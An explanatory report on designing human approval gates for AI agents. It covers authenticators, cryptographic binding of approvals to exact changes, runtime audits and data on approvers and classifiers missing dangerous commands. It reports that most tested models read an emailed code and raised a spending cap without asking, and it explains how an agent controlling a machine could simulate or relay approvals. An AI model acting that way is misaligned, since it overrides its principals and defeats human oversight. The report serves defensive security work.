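The table compares the common ways of confirming an approval when the agent can operate the approver's computer and read what is on it, but can't operate her phone or press a button on a separate key. "Relay" means using a response she gave for one purpose to satisfy a different request.

| Method | Can the agent's machine read or produce it? | Can someone relay it? | Does it name the change? | Effort for the approver |
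|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | Yes | Only in the agent's words | One word |
| Emailed code | Yes, if it can open the inbox | Yes | Only if the gate describes the change in the email | Find the email and copy a code |
| Time-based code from an app | Yes, once she types it | Yes, while the code is valid | No | Open the app and copy six digits |
| Push prompt on a phone | No | There is no code to relay, but she may accept a prompt she didn't expect | Yes, if the app shows text from the gate | One tap |
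| Push prompt with number matching | It can read the number but can't enter it on the phone | Less easily, because she must enter the number shown for that session | As for a plain push prompt; the number names only a session | Read and type a short number |
| Synced passkey | Possibly, if a copy is on that machine | Not from another website | Not by itself | Fingerprint, face or device PIN |
| Hardware key without a display | It can't copy the private key or touch the key | Not from another website | Not by itself | Carry the key, enter a PIN and touch it |

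Emailed codes fail in practice as well as in principle. When Breckenridge and colleagues gave agents a task blocked by a spending cap, most of the models they tested read the emailed code and raised the cap without asking anyone.

Time-based codes have a weakness that doesn't depend on the agent. The app and the gate calculate each code from the same secret, so the gate could have produced it too. The record therefore can't prove to an auditor that the approver, rather than the gate's operator, gave the approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested this formally by replacing the passkey in its design with a shared secret. The other tested properties still held, but the record could no longer prove to outsiders who had given the approval.

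A person who receives many push prompts may eventually accept one that she had nothing to do with. Number matching solves this by making her type a number from the screen where the request began, so she can't accept a prompt without looking at that screen. She still can't tell from the number what the request will do.

For the online shop, a push prompt that shows the server's name and asks for a fingerprint is probably enough for approving a server restart during a sale. Fetching a hardware key is justified for approving the removal of a database column, since the approver rarely makes such decisions and a mistake does much more harm than a few seconds' delay.

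### What NIST requires

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) define three authentication assurance levels (AALs). AAL2 requires proof of two distinct factors, and the service must offer a phishing-resistant option. AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant authenticator with a non-exportable private key.

An authenticator resists phishing if a fake site can't obtain anything from it that works on the real one. Codes that a person types don't qualify, because the person can type them into a fake site. The guidelines prohibit sending one-time codes by email, and they no longer accept a push prompt that only asks the user to approve. They still accept number matching at AAL2.

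Corbado, a passkey software vendor, points out that synced passkeys meet AAL2. They can't meet AAL3 because it requires non-exportable keys, and syncing a key means exporting it. A gate that requires AAL3 for its most dangerous changes therefore needs device-bound keys.

NIST wrote these levels for signing in to an account. An approval gate has to be stricter and should ask for a new signature for every request in the approval tier. If the database owner signed in with her hardware key at nine o'clock, her browser may stay signed in all day. An approval at three o'clock that relies on that session shows only that someone or something used her browser.

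### Enrolment, lost keys and revocation

A gate trusts whichever public key it has on file, so anyone who can add a key can approve changes. Registering an approver's key, called enrolment, therefore needs at least as much protection as approval.

The first key is the hardest to protect, because the approver has no earlier key to confirm it with. If a gate lets anyone with access to an account register its first key, an agent that gets into an unused account could register a key and become an approver. *Approve What, Exactly?* prevents this with a one-time enrolment link sent to the approver by a route the agent can't use. This link is important to the paper's formal analysis, in which four proven guarantees failed without the assumption that only the device's holder can enrol the first key. One of the four was the guarantee that a verified signature came from the approver's device.

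Phone apps have the same problem if their activation code appears on a computer that the agent can read. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the push app Duo enrols phones this way, and its documentation doesn't specify whether it rejects phones that lack attestation. An organisation can avoid the problem by enrolling approvers in person, on a computer where no agent runs, with a colleague who knows them.

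Each approver should enrol two keys from the start and keep the spare somewhere safe. If she loses one, she can sign in with the other, remove the lost key and request a replacement. An approver with a single key needs another way to recover, which in many organisations is an emailed link or a call to the help desk. The gate is then only as strong as that fallback. Breckenridge and colleagues note that push apps often allow recovery through text messages, exported codes or a backup. These methods are sensible for ordinary accounts, where being locked out is the more common problem, but they undo the guarantee that an approval gate needs.

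Recovery should therefore repeat the original enrolment, with another approver's confirmation, which takes hours or days. In the meantime, requests should go to a second approver with her own key. This is better than letting the first approver use a weaker method for one urgent change.

If an approver loses a key that requires a PIN, the organisation has some time to respond, because a standard FIDO2 hardware key locks after eight wrong attempts. Even so, the gate should stop accepting the key immediately. WebAuthn has no central list of revoked keys, so an approver who registered the same device with several services has to report the loss to each one. The gate should also cancel any approval signed with the lost key if the executor hasn't yet made the change. It has to keep the old public key in its records, marked with the time of revocation, or auditors can't verify earlier approvals.

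Adding or removing an approver's key is a change of privilege, so the agent shouldn't be able to request it, and a second person should have to approve it.

### The proof that approval needs a trusted device

Breckenridge and colleagues proved that better software can't remove the need for a separate device. They use the term I-HITL ("inalienable human-in-the-loop") for human approval that the agent cannot take over.

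The parties in the model are the approver, the machine the agent controls, and the service that carries out the action. Every message between the approver and the service passes through the agent's machine. A good protocol has to satisfy two conditions. Completeness means the service accepts a real approval when nobody interferes. Approval-binding means the service accepts an approval for an action only if the approver saw a request for that action and approved it.

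Their first main theorem is that no protocol can satisfy both conditions with only these three parties. In the model, the approver starts with no secret that the agent's machine lacks, so the machine can simulate her every step in the protocol, including the final yes. To the service, the simulated exchange is identical to a real one. Completeness requires the service to accept the real exchange, so it must also accept the simulated one, which violates approval-binding.

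The argument holds however sophisticated the protocol is. More encryption between the agent's machine and the service doesn't help, because the agent controls one end of the connection. The model doesn't cover a password that the approver set earlier on a clean machine, but the agent's machine receives that password as soon as she types it there.

The remedy is to add a trusted device, which can keep secrets, calculate signatures and stay outside the agent's control. The second main theorem says exactly what the device must be able to do. A protocol that satisfies both conditions exists if, and only if, both of these are true:

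- The device can show the approver something that the agent can't read, or can receive something from her that the agent can't forge.
- The device can receive something from the service that the agent can't read, or can send the service something that the agent can't forge.

A trusted device is therefore necessary, but it also needs a secure connection to both the approver and the service. Attestation provides the connection to the service. Without it, the service can't tell whether the public key it enrolled belongs to the device or to the agent. The connection to the approver depends on the device's display and buttons.

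Breckenridge and colleagues also consider an approver who wants to delegate her approvals to an agent, perhaps to save time, and blame the agent if something goes wrong. If she can copy the private key out of the device, she can give the agent the copy, and the service can't distinguish the agent's signatures from hers. The guarantee is "strong" if it holds even against such an approver and "weak" if it relies on her honesty. If each of the 71 approvals at Bashi AI had required a touch on a key that the technical lead couldn't copy, the record would show that he gave every one, but not that he read the code.

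| Device | Connection to the approver | Connection to the service | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key without a display | A button, but the agent's machine describes the action | Attested key that nobody can copy | None |
| Duo push app with a fingerprint or face check | Text in the app and a biometric check | No attestation that the service can verify | None, unless the service trusts Duo to check |
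| Ledger hardware wallet with a key made from the recovery phrase | Its own screen and buttons | Attested key, but the owner can copy it | Weak |
| Wultra Talisman token | Its own screen and keypad | Attested key that nobody can copy | Strong |
| Countersign phone app | App screen and a biometric check | Key and app attested through Google or Apple | Strong, if the phone's operating system is intact |

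The proofs assume that cryptography is perfect, that the service is honest and has correctly identified the owner of each device it enrolls, and that an agent can't physically press a button. The model doesn't cover whether the approver reads the request, so even the strong guarantee holds for an approver who approves everything.

### What a key without a display signs

An ordinary hardware key fails in this comparison only because it has no display. It signs a challenge from the computer, and the approver relies on the computer's screen to learn what the challenge stands for. If the agent controls the screen, she may read about the archive migration while the key signs the challenge for a different migration. Her touch shows that she agreed to something, but the signature is not evidence of what she saw.

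An organisation can still use ordinary keys if the approver plugs one into a computer that no agent can operate, or uses a passkey on her phone, and reads the request on a page served directly by the gate. The computer or phone then serves as the trusted display. The gate can't normally verify this setup, because the key's attestation covers the key and not the computer, so it has to rely on the organisation's rules about which machines approvers use.

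Devices with their own screens avoid this reliance. With the Talisman, a token that banks and companies issue to their customers, the service encodes the action in the WebAuthn challenge. The token shows the action on its screen and signs only after the user enters a PIN on its keypad. Ledger's hardware wallets could do the same if someone wrote an app for it.

Countersign, the prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, uses the approver's existing phone. The app shows the action, asks for a fingerprint or face, and signs the exact text on the screen. Before it trusts the app, the service checks evidence from Google or Apple that the app is genuine. Apple's evidence doesn't show whether someone has removed the iPhone's built-in protections, and on Android an attack on the operating system after the phone has started can go unnoticed. Google offered a safer design, Android Protected Confirmation,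 in which secure hardware drew the prompt and signed what it displayed. Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it cost a lot to maintain.

An app with a good display can also fail because the signature doesn't cover the displayed text. Breckenridge and colleagues found this problem in the app from World, which issues credentials showing that an account belongs to a real person. The app can display a description of the action, but its cryptographic proof doesn't include that description, so an auditor can't later confirm what the user read.

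### Products that sign individual actions

Makers of hardware keys have started selling them for approving agents' actions. Yubico released YubiKey firmware 5.8 on 21 July 2026, according to an article reposted by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

The main addition for approvals is an extension, described in Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, that signs a message exactly as the application supplies it. An auditor could check such a signature directly against the text of the change request. In ordinary WebAuthn, a key signs the challenge together with data from the browser and the device, so anyone who checks the signature later needs all of that data. The extension also signs approvals with a separate key that can't be used to log in.

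The extension is a preview that Yubico has proposed for the next version of WebAuthn, and the company expects details to change. Organisations that need hardware validated under the US government's FIPS standard can't use it yet, because Yubico's validated keys still run firmware 5.7.4.

The new YubiKey signature can prove which text the key signed and that somebody touched the key. The YubiKey still has no display, so the approver has to rely on another screen to see that text. The technology therefore doesn't support the statement by Yubico's chief product officer, in the Yubico launch announcement, that the new firmware provides the "dynamic verification of human intent" organisations need. Nor does it support the stronger claim, in the article reposted by the FIDO Alliance, that a touch proves "a human consciously authorized that specific action".

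IBM, Auth0 and Yubico have also described a joint design in a Yubico blog post co-written by Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting. IBM's agents propose actions, and a policy engine decides which ones need a person's approval. For those, Auth0's identity service sends the approver a request through a separate channel, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The approver touches a YubiKey to approve the action. According to the post, the touch shows that a specific, verified person was present, prevents anyone from replaying the approval, and stops the approver from later denying having given it.

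These are the vendors' own claims, and the post gives no test results or description of exactly what the key signs. *Approve What, Exactly?* explains that the standard carrying the request, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), issues a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, and that the details come from the system that made the request. CIBA doesn't produce a signature over those details, so an auditor checking what the approver accepted would have to trust the records of that system and of Auth0, unless the companies have added their own signature. The design still improves on a typed yes by sending the request outside the agent's chat and by reserving the key for high-risk actions.

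### A simulation in which the second device made no difference

*Approve What, Exactly?* tested two versions of the same approval gate against simulated attacks. In the first, trusted code displayed the request on the agent's computer, and the simulated approver confirmed it there without a signature. In the second, the same display appeared on a phone, and a passkey signed the approval.

The results were identical in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every test based on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent. The other three differed only because the phone version had an extra feature, standing approvals for similar actions. Standing approvals lowered the success rate of one attack from 20 per cent to zero against a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 30 to 70 per cent against a careless one.

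The experiment couldn't have shown a benefit from the phone. The simulated attackers controlled the agent but never the display on its computer, so both versions showed the approver the same accurate request. A second device helps when the first display misstates the request or when software can press the confirm button, and neither happened in any trial. The approvers were programs, so the experiment also couldn't show whether people read more carefully when they have to pick up a phone.

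The I-HITL theorems make the opposite assumption, that the agent controls everything on its machine, and so conclude that a separate device is essential. An organisation has to judge which assumption fits its setup. If agents run on a locked-down server and the database owner approves changes from a laptop they can't reach, a second device adds little protection against them. It adds much more if her coding agent can operate the browser she uses to approve changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* also recommends the phone when someone else may later need to verify an approval, because a click on the agent's computer leaves no signature to check.

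## Making an approval valid for one change, once

The owner of the orders database has now signed the revised migration, which archives the discount codes before it drops the column. Her signature restricts the executor only if the executor checks the signature against the change it is about to run and refuses to accept the same signature twice. *KedgeFlow* lists the conditions under which an approval must keep its exact parameters: concurrent operations, retries, stale authority, and attempts with unknown outcomes.

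### One change, one digest

A digest can identify a change only if the same change always produces the same bytes. Software often stores changes as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and the same content can be written in JSON in many ways. For example, two programs may write the table and column fields in different orders. The two texts have different digests, so an executor that rebuilt the text in a different order would reject a valid approval.

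A canonical form is a single agreed way to write a piece of data. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' actions, uses the scheme so that two systems that evaluate an action independently compute the same digest, even if they use different programming languages.

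The same text can have different effects, even when requests are written in a standard format. A relative file path, for example, points to different files depending on the directory the command runs in. The gateway in *Approve What, Exactly?* therefore makes paths absolute, follows symbolic links (files that point to other files) and stores shell commands as lists of arguments before it computes the digest. It also rejects any field that the tool's definition doesn't include.

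Two different texts can also have the same effect, so a digest of the text won't match if an agent resubmits a refused script with a new comment. *CAVA* (2026), a protocol for governing agents' actions, translates each action into a small standard record of its meaning, then attaches approvals and refusals to the digest of that record. This works well for recognising refusals. For approving a migration, a digest of the exact script is safer, because a wrong match would let a script run that nobody had read. Wrong matches happen when a gate normalises too much. For example, Report.txt and report.txt are usually different files on Linux, so a gate that put all paths in lower case would give the same change to either file the same digest.

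For the orders migration, the canonical record might contain the following (all values in this example are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Target | Production orders database, table orders |
| Script, stored byte for byte | Copy discount_code into an archive table, then drop the column |
| Required state | Table structure version 318 |
| Requested by | Migration agent, session 77 |
| Created | 10:05 on 8 October |
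| Expires | 16:00 on 8 October |

The agent's explanation stays out of the record, so the approver signs only what will run.

### From digest to execution

*Approve What, Exactly?* computes two hashes:

digest = SHA-256(canonical form of the change)

challenge = SHA-256(canonical form of {purpose, digest, request number, nonce, standing approval})

The change record includes the expiry, so the digest covers it. The purpose field is a fixed label that stops a signature given for something else, such as logging in, from counting as an approval. The standing approval field is empty unless the approver also agrees to later changes. The fields also need to stay separate, because if the gate joined their values, request 12 with nonce 345 would produce the same text as request 123 with nonce 45.

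The owner's key signs the challenge. The gate checks the signature against the challenge it issued and confirms that the request is still pending and hasn't expired.

Next, an executor has to claim the approval. Many organisations run two executors in case one fails. If each reads the status and then writes "used", both may read "approved" before either writes, and both will run the migration. The gate prevents this with an atomic step, which happens completely or not at all and which no other operation can interrupt. In a database, this can be a single command that changes request 2291 from approved to used only if it is still approved and the time is before 16:00. The command succeeds for only one executor, and the other stops.

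The successful executor runs the change stored with the request, so the agent needs to supply only the request number. If the agent also resubmits the arguments and their digest differs, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing.

| Time on 8 October | Status | What the gate adds to request 2291 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Pending | Canonical change, digest 7be1…04c9 |
| 11:18 | Pending | Nonce 5f20…d3a7, challenge c96b…118e |
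| 11:20 | Approved | Owner's signature and the identifier of her key |
| 15:30 | Used | Name of the executor, result of its check on the database |
| 15:31 | Completed | 96,114 codes archived, column dropped, structure version 319 |

Each element prevents a different failure:

| Element | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Canonical form | Two programs compute different digests for one change, and the gate rejects a valid approval |
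| Digest in the challenge | Approval of the archive migration also authorises a script that drops the column without archiving anything |
| Request number | One approval serves two identical requests |
| Nonce | A signature collected before the gate asked for it is accepted later |
| Expiry | An approval given in October takes effect in December |
| Atomic change of status | Two executors run the migration |
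| Execution of the stored change | The executor runs a resubmitted script that nobody approved |

*Approve What, Exactly?* simulated four kinds of misuse: changed arguments, reuse, a new recipient, and a file link redirected after approval. Approving a whole session instead of a particular change failed against all four every time. The full design stopped all four in every trial. The researchers expected this because binding an approval to one change removes the opportunity for such misuse, so the trials mainly confirm that their software works as intended.

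A person can sometimes approve the exact content of a change before the agent starts. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes an agent that asks a hardware device to sign software changes. If the operator has already reviewed the exact patch, the operator registers its digest using a command the agent doesn't have, and the software rejects any other content in under a millisecond. If the agent has yet to write the patch, a person must approve the result, and if nobody answers, the request is refused.

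The same work shows why an approval needs to cover content, not just a name. Two language models judged signing requests from details such as the file name, without seeing the document. They approved a substitute document in all 60 trials where its name looked plausible.

### Why codes and counters need extra rules

A time-based code stays correct for one time step, usually 30 seconds, so someone could use it twice. RFC 6238, the standard for these codes, therefore requires the verifier to reject a code it has already accepted. A gate that uses these codes has to store each approver's last accepted code.

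Even with this rule, the code could still be used once for a change other than the approved one. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, substituting the arguments after approval always succeeded when a code was the only evidence of approval.

WebAuthn signatures include a counter that many devices increase with each use. The counter helps websites detect cloned keys, but it can't replace a fresh challenge. Some devices always report zero, which the standard allows. Checking that the counter has risen can also miss an old signature that never reached the gate. If the owner signs a request and her browser crashes before sending the signature, that signature may still have a higher counter a week later than the last one the gate received. A gate that issues a new challenge each time will reject it.

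### The precedent in payment rules

European payment rules already apply the same principle. As *Approve What, Exactly?* explains, a 2018 European Commission regulation requires the authentication code for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while authenticating, and changing either invalidates the code. The regulation's term for this is dynamic linking.

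An approval gate has to cover the whole of a database migration because no pair of fields describes most of what matters about it, as amount and payee do for a payment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the payment principle to purchases by agents. The user signs either the contents of the shopping cart or limits on purchases the agent will make later. In the same tests, AP2's checks rejected every attempt to alter a signed purchase. But the sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same. And a spending limit caps the combined total only if the developer records earlier purchases and adds them up.

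### When the system changes after the approval

The owner signed the approval at 11:20, and the migration will run at 15:30. Suppose that at 14:00 another team deploys a new version of the shop's checkout that writes to discount_code again. The script still matches the approved digest, but dropping the column would now break the checkout.

Infrastructure tools offer a partial defence called a saved plan. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud resources, can write its intended actions to a file, which someone reviews before Terraform applies it. Terraform rejects the plan as stale if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since it wrote the plan, but this check can miss changes made outside Terraform.

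A version precondition moves the check into the system that holds the data. Each object has a version that changes with every edit, and a command specifies the version it is meant to change. Kubernetes, which manages applications across groups of servers, rejects an update that specifies an old version. It compares the versions and makes the update in one step, so no other edit can happen between the comparison and the update.

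For the orders migration, the precondition is that the table's structure is still at version 318. If someone had lengthened discount_code from 8 to 20 characters since the dry run, the version would be 319 and the migration would stop before it cut any codes short. The precondition shouldn't cover the table's rows, because new orders change them all day and the migration could never start.

The new checkout doesn't alter the table's structure, so this precondition would miss it. A broader drift check could catch it. In He and Yu's *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, approvers sign the change together with a digest of the evidence, such as service measurements, the current configuration and an incident ticket. Immediately before execution, the executor compares the live system with that evidence and stops if the difference exceeds a policy limit. In their example, reviewers approve a firewall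 change, but the executor abandons it because the firewall's configuration has changed since. For the orders migration, the executor would read the query log again, find the writes since 14:00 and cancel the request. The agent could then submit a new request with new evidence for the owner to judge.

He and Yu's executor also checks whether the approval has expired and whether the policy has changed. It compares the approval's revocation epoch with the current one. The organisation raises this number to cancel all outstanding approvals at once, for example after a break-in. If the executor can't obtain the current number, it refuses high-risk changes.

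He and Yu tested a prototype with 2,500 attempts on a single workstation, using simulated cloud services. The tests can show that the checks are feasible, but not how often a drift check would catch a harmful difference in a real system. The drift limit is also hard to set because production systems change constantly. A strict limit will cancel many sound changes, and a loose one will miss some harmful differences. The system can still drift in the short interval between the check and the change, so the executor should also use a version precondition where the system supports one.

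### Retries after a crash

It is safer for the executor to mark an approval as used before starting the change than after finishing it. If it waits until the end and crashes at 15:30, partway through the migration, the change may already have run while the approval still looks unused, and the restarted executor will run it again. Marking the approval first means that, after a crash, it may be used up even though the change never ran. But a missing change is easy to request again, whereas a second payment may be hard to recover.

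The gate must then find out what happened. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), a draft format for recording agents' actions, distinguishes an attempt that a system dispatched from a result that it observed. In this format, the record for request 2291 would show an attempt at 15:30 and no result. An engineer or a program can check whether the column still exists in the database. Until one of them does, the gate should show the outcome as unknown rather than failed, since "failed" could prompt a retry.

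A retry under the same approval is safe if the target system can recognise it. The executor sends the request number with the command, and the target rejects any number it has already processed. Some databases let the executor record the request number and make the structural change in one transaction, so that a crash leaves either both or neither. If the target can't recognise a retry, someone should establish the current state before the executor asks for a new approval.

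The gate should also block a change if it can't record the approval. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design decision for agent software in a website management system, corrected a defect of this kind. When the software failed to record an approval, it logged a warning and continued, so a destructive change could run with no record of who had approved it. Under the new rule, an approval that the software can't record doesn't authorise a change, and neither does one with a missing or incorrect digest.

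### Limits on standing approvals

A standing approval covers later similar changes, so the gate has to define "similar" precisely. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, the gateway builds the standing approval from the change on the screen, and the approver signs the standing approval's digest as part of the challenge. Every argument stays fixed except amounts, which have a maximum, and free text, which has a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. Each standing approval applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

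The gateway also counts changes across all of a user's standing approvals. By default, a user's sixth change within ten minutes, or a total above 200 dollars, requires a new approval even if a standing approval covers it. This reduces the harm a careless approval can do but doesn't eliminate it, because one approval given without reading the request also covers later uses.

For the online shop, a standing approval could allow three restarts of web server 7 during the next two hours, as long as at least nine servers are running. The executor has to check the number of running servers before each restart, because the approver saw it only once. A standing approval is unsuitable for dropping database columns, since each column may have different users.

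A standing approval also has to identify the content it covers, not just its name. Sambrook and Sovio cite a code editor that kept trusting a tool's configuration by name after someone had edited it. The user's one-time approval therefore covered commands that hadn't existed when it was given. If the approval had included a digest of the configuration, any edit would have invalidated the approval.

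### Receipts for people outside the organisation

An auditor may need to verify the owner's approval without trusting the shop's records. The gate can provide a receipt containing the canonical change, the request number, the nonce, the signature and the data that the owner's key signed. The auditor recomputes the digest and challenge, then checks the signature with the owner's public key. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, this check works offline and takes about a seventh of a millisecond.

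The gate has to keep the full change for this to work, because nobody can reconstruct a migration from its digest. The auditor also needs evidence that the public key belonged to the owner at the time, which comes from the enrolment records. With both, the receipt shows that the owner's key signed this change for this request. It doesn't show that the change ran, or ran only once. As separate evidence of execution, the executor in He and Yu's design signs a record of the result, the time and a digest of the system's state afterwards, and the log links this record to the approval.

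*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a common format for receipts in which a named approver signs one exact action. Anyone with the receipt can check it, even outside the organisation that ran the agent. This proposal, Mih's and the one on Acta receipts are all individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. None of the three is a standard, so an organisation that adopts one should expect it to change.

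### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers often rely on the approval feature that comes with their agent runtime, the software that runs the model and its tools. *Approve What, Exactly?* audited ten runtimes. It tested nine with a stand-in for the language model, so that the model's behaviour couldn't affect the results, and examined the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its released code. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which binding could be measured, three bound the approval to the change, one did so partly and four did not.

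| Mechanism | Binding | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Yes | Runs exactly the approved code |
| Model Context Protocol, Python SDK | Yes | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | Partly | Rejects mismatched confirmations, but depends on the integrity of its session store |
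| LangGraph | No | Uses whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Agno | No | Uses whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Pydantic AI | No | Takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | No (low severity) | Later code can alter arguments that an earlier check approved |

The researchers didn't count an approver's own edits as a failure. In the four failures, nothing outside the agent's run compared the approved change with the one about to execute.

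The single-use limit had a similar weakness. In five mechanisms, an approval worked once in a normal run but worked again after someone restored the run to an earlier saved state, because the restore overwrote the record of its use. Engineers restore saved states for ordinary reasons, including crashes, so the gate has to keep its record of used approvals outside that state.

The researchers judged from the programming interfaces' documentation and code that no runtime produced an approval record a third party could verify. The runtimes stored approvals as unsigned values in the state of the run. The researchers did not test this finding, unlike their results on binding.

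The audit also didn't cover the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, and new releases may change its results. For example, the latest version of Agno tested no longer ran an action twice when its approval was repeated, though it still didn't bind the approval to the action's arguments. A development team can add the missing checks to any of these runtimes by storing approvals and approved changes in a separate service.

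### Microsoft's action-bound design

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software for controlling what agents do. An early example of its approval settings, in a Microsoft community post, required two approvals and set a 30-minute limit. Settings like these determine who must approve and how quickly, but not what the approval covers.

In June 2026, the project accepted ADR 0030, a design that also covers this. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, the gate computes a digest of the whole action, checks it before execution and uses up the approval when the action runs. It blocks the action if any check fails. A language model's output may be advisory but can't replace a human approval. The gate also keeps a log in which each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so later edits are detectable.

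The researchers called this the strongest design by another developer that they had tested. It rejected changed arguments, added fields and reused approvals. They found two limitations, which the project acknowledges. The software writes some decimal numbers differently from RFC 8785, so a checker in another programming language would have computed a different digest for three of the five numbers they tried. The checker would then reject a valid approval, which is inconvenient but safe. The software also accepted 50 pending requests at once, because it leaves such limits to the system around it.

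ADR 0030 lets an organisation ensure that only the approved change runs, but it doesn't include the approver's own signature over the action. An outside auditor therefore has to trust the organisation's log to establish who approved the change. If that is a problem, the organisation can add a hardware-bound signature to the same digest.

### What the formal proof establishes

Because tests can cover only a limited number of cases, *Approve What, Exactly?* also analysed its design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds counterexamples. In the model, a fully hostile agent chooses every request, sees every signature and can send the gate any message, over any number of sessions.

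The design meets its main guarantees under three assumptions: that the approver decides from the trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation, that only the holder of the approver's device can register the first key, and that the page shows the same change that the device signs.

| Guarantee | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution, unless it is a standing approval | None |
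| The approver's device signed the change that ran | Closed enrolment |
| A third party can verify which change the device signed | Closed enrolment |
| The approver agreed to the change that ran | All three |
| A change under a standing approval stays within its signed limits | All three |

Tamarin found a failure when any one assumption was removed. In one case, the agent's explanation describes a payment of 5 to Alice, but the change pays 500 to someone else. An approver who relies on the explanation approves the change, and her device signs the digest of the larger payment. The signature guarantees still hold, so the receipt is valid evidence that she approved a payment she didn't intend.

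The researchers also removed parts of the design to see which guarantees depended on them. Without the step that marks an approval as used, only single use failed. When the approval covered a session instead of a particular change, single use held but both guarantees linking the approval to the change failed. An organisation assessing a product therefore can't infer either property from the other.

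The model leaves out the nonce and expiry, because a fresh request number already makes each approval distinct. It also leaves out the free text that can vary under a standing approval. None of the main guarantees covers a production system that changes after the approval, so an organisation still needs the drift check. The proof covers the protocol but not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it, so a programming error could still break a proven guarantee.

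## How often approvers notice a harmful change

A signature can prove that a database's owner approved a migration, but not that she would have refused a harmful one. Some of the most detailed recent evidence on how people decide whether to approve an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file.

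### Anthropic's approval data

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

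An approval rate can't measure how often approvers notice a harmful change. Most commands are harmless, so even an approver who never made a mistake would approve nearly all of them. And a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues explain that people accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

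### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to measure the catch rate directly. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

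Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that acts as an automated approver. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
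| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to spot too. Stopping every command that either the classifier or a tester rejected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

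The testers caught the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit probably explains the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

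The result doesn't transfer directly to production approval. Some differences should make the owner of the orders database more likely than the testers to notice a bad change. The testers had no responsibility for the system, had nothing to lose if they were wrong, and saw a command in the middle of other work. She would see a request with a dry run and a list of affected users, perhaps a few times a day. Other differences could make her less likely to notice. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, and their commands were clearly dangerous, while dropping an apparently unused column looks like routine cleanup.

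### What the catch rate means over 10,000 requests

Suppose a company's approvers receive 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the 9,950 harmless ones. The table compares a team that performs as Anthropic's testers did with one that catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests. The 2 per cent is an assumption, because Anthropic published no false refusal rate for the testers.

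| Catch rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests that run | Harmless requests refused | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 7 | 43 | 199 | 97.9% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 199 | 97.6% |

Both teams approve about 98 per cent of requests, but one lets through more than eight times as many harmful changes as the other. A manager who saw only the approval rates couldn't tell which team was paying attention. Anthropic's 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show whether approvers were paying attention either.

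### The classifier's false refusals

The 89 per cent catch rate means little without a false refusal rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Anthropic did not report one for the experiment. In March it had tested an earlier version of the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, checks each action, and a slower stage reasons about the actions that the filter flags.

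| | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, from 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

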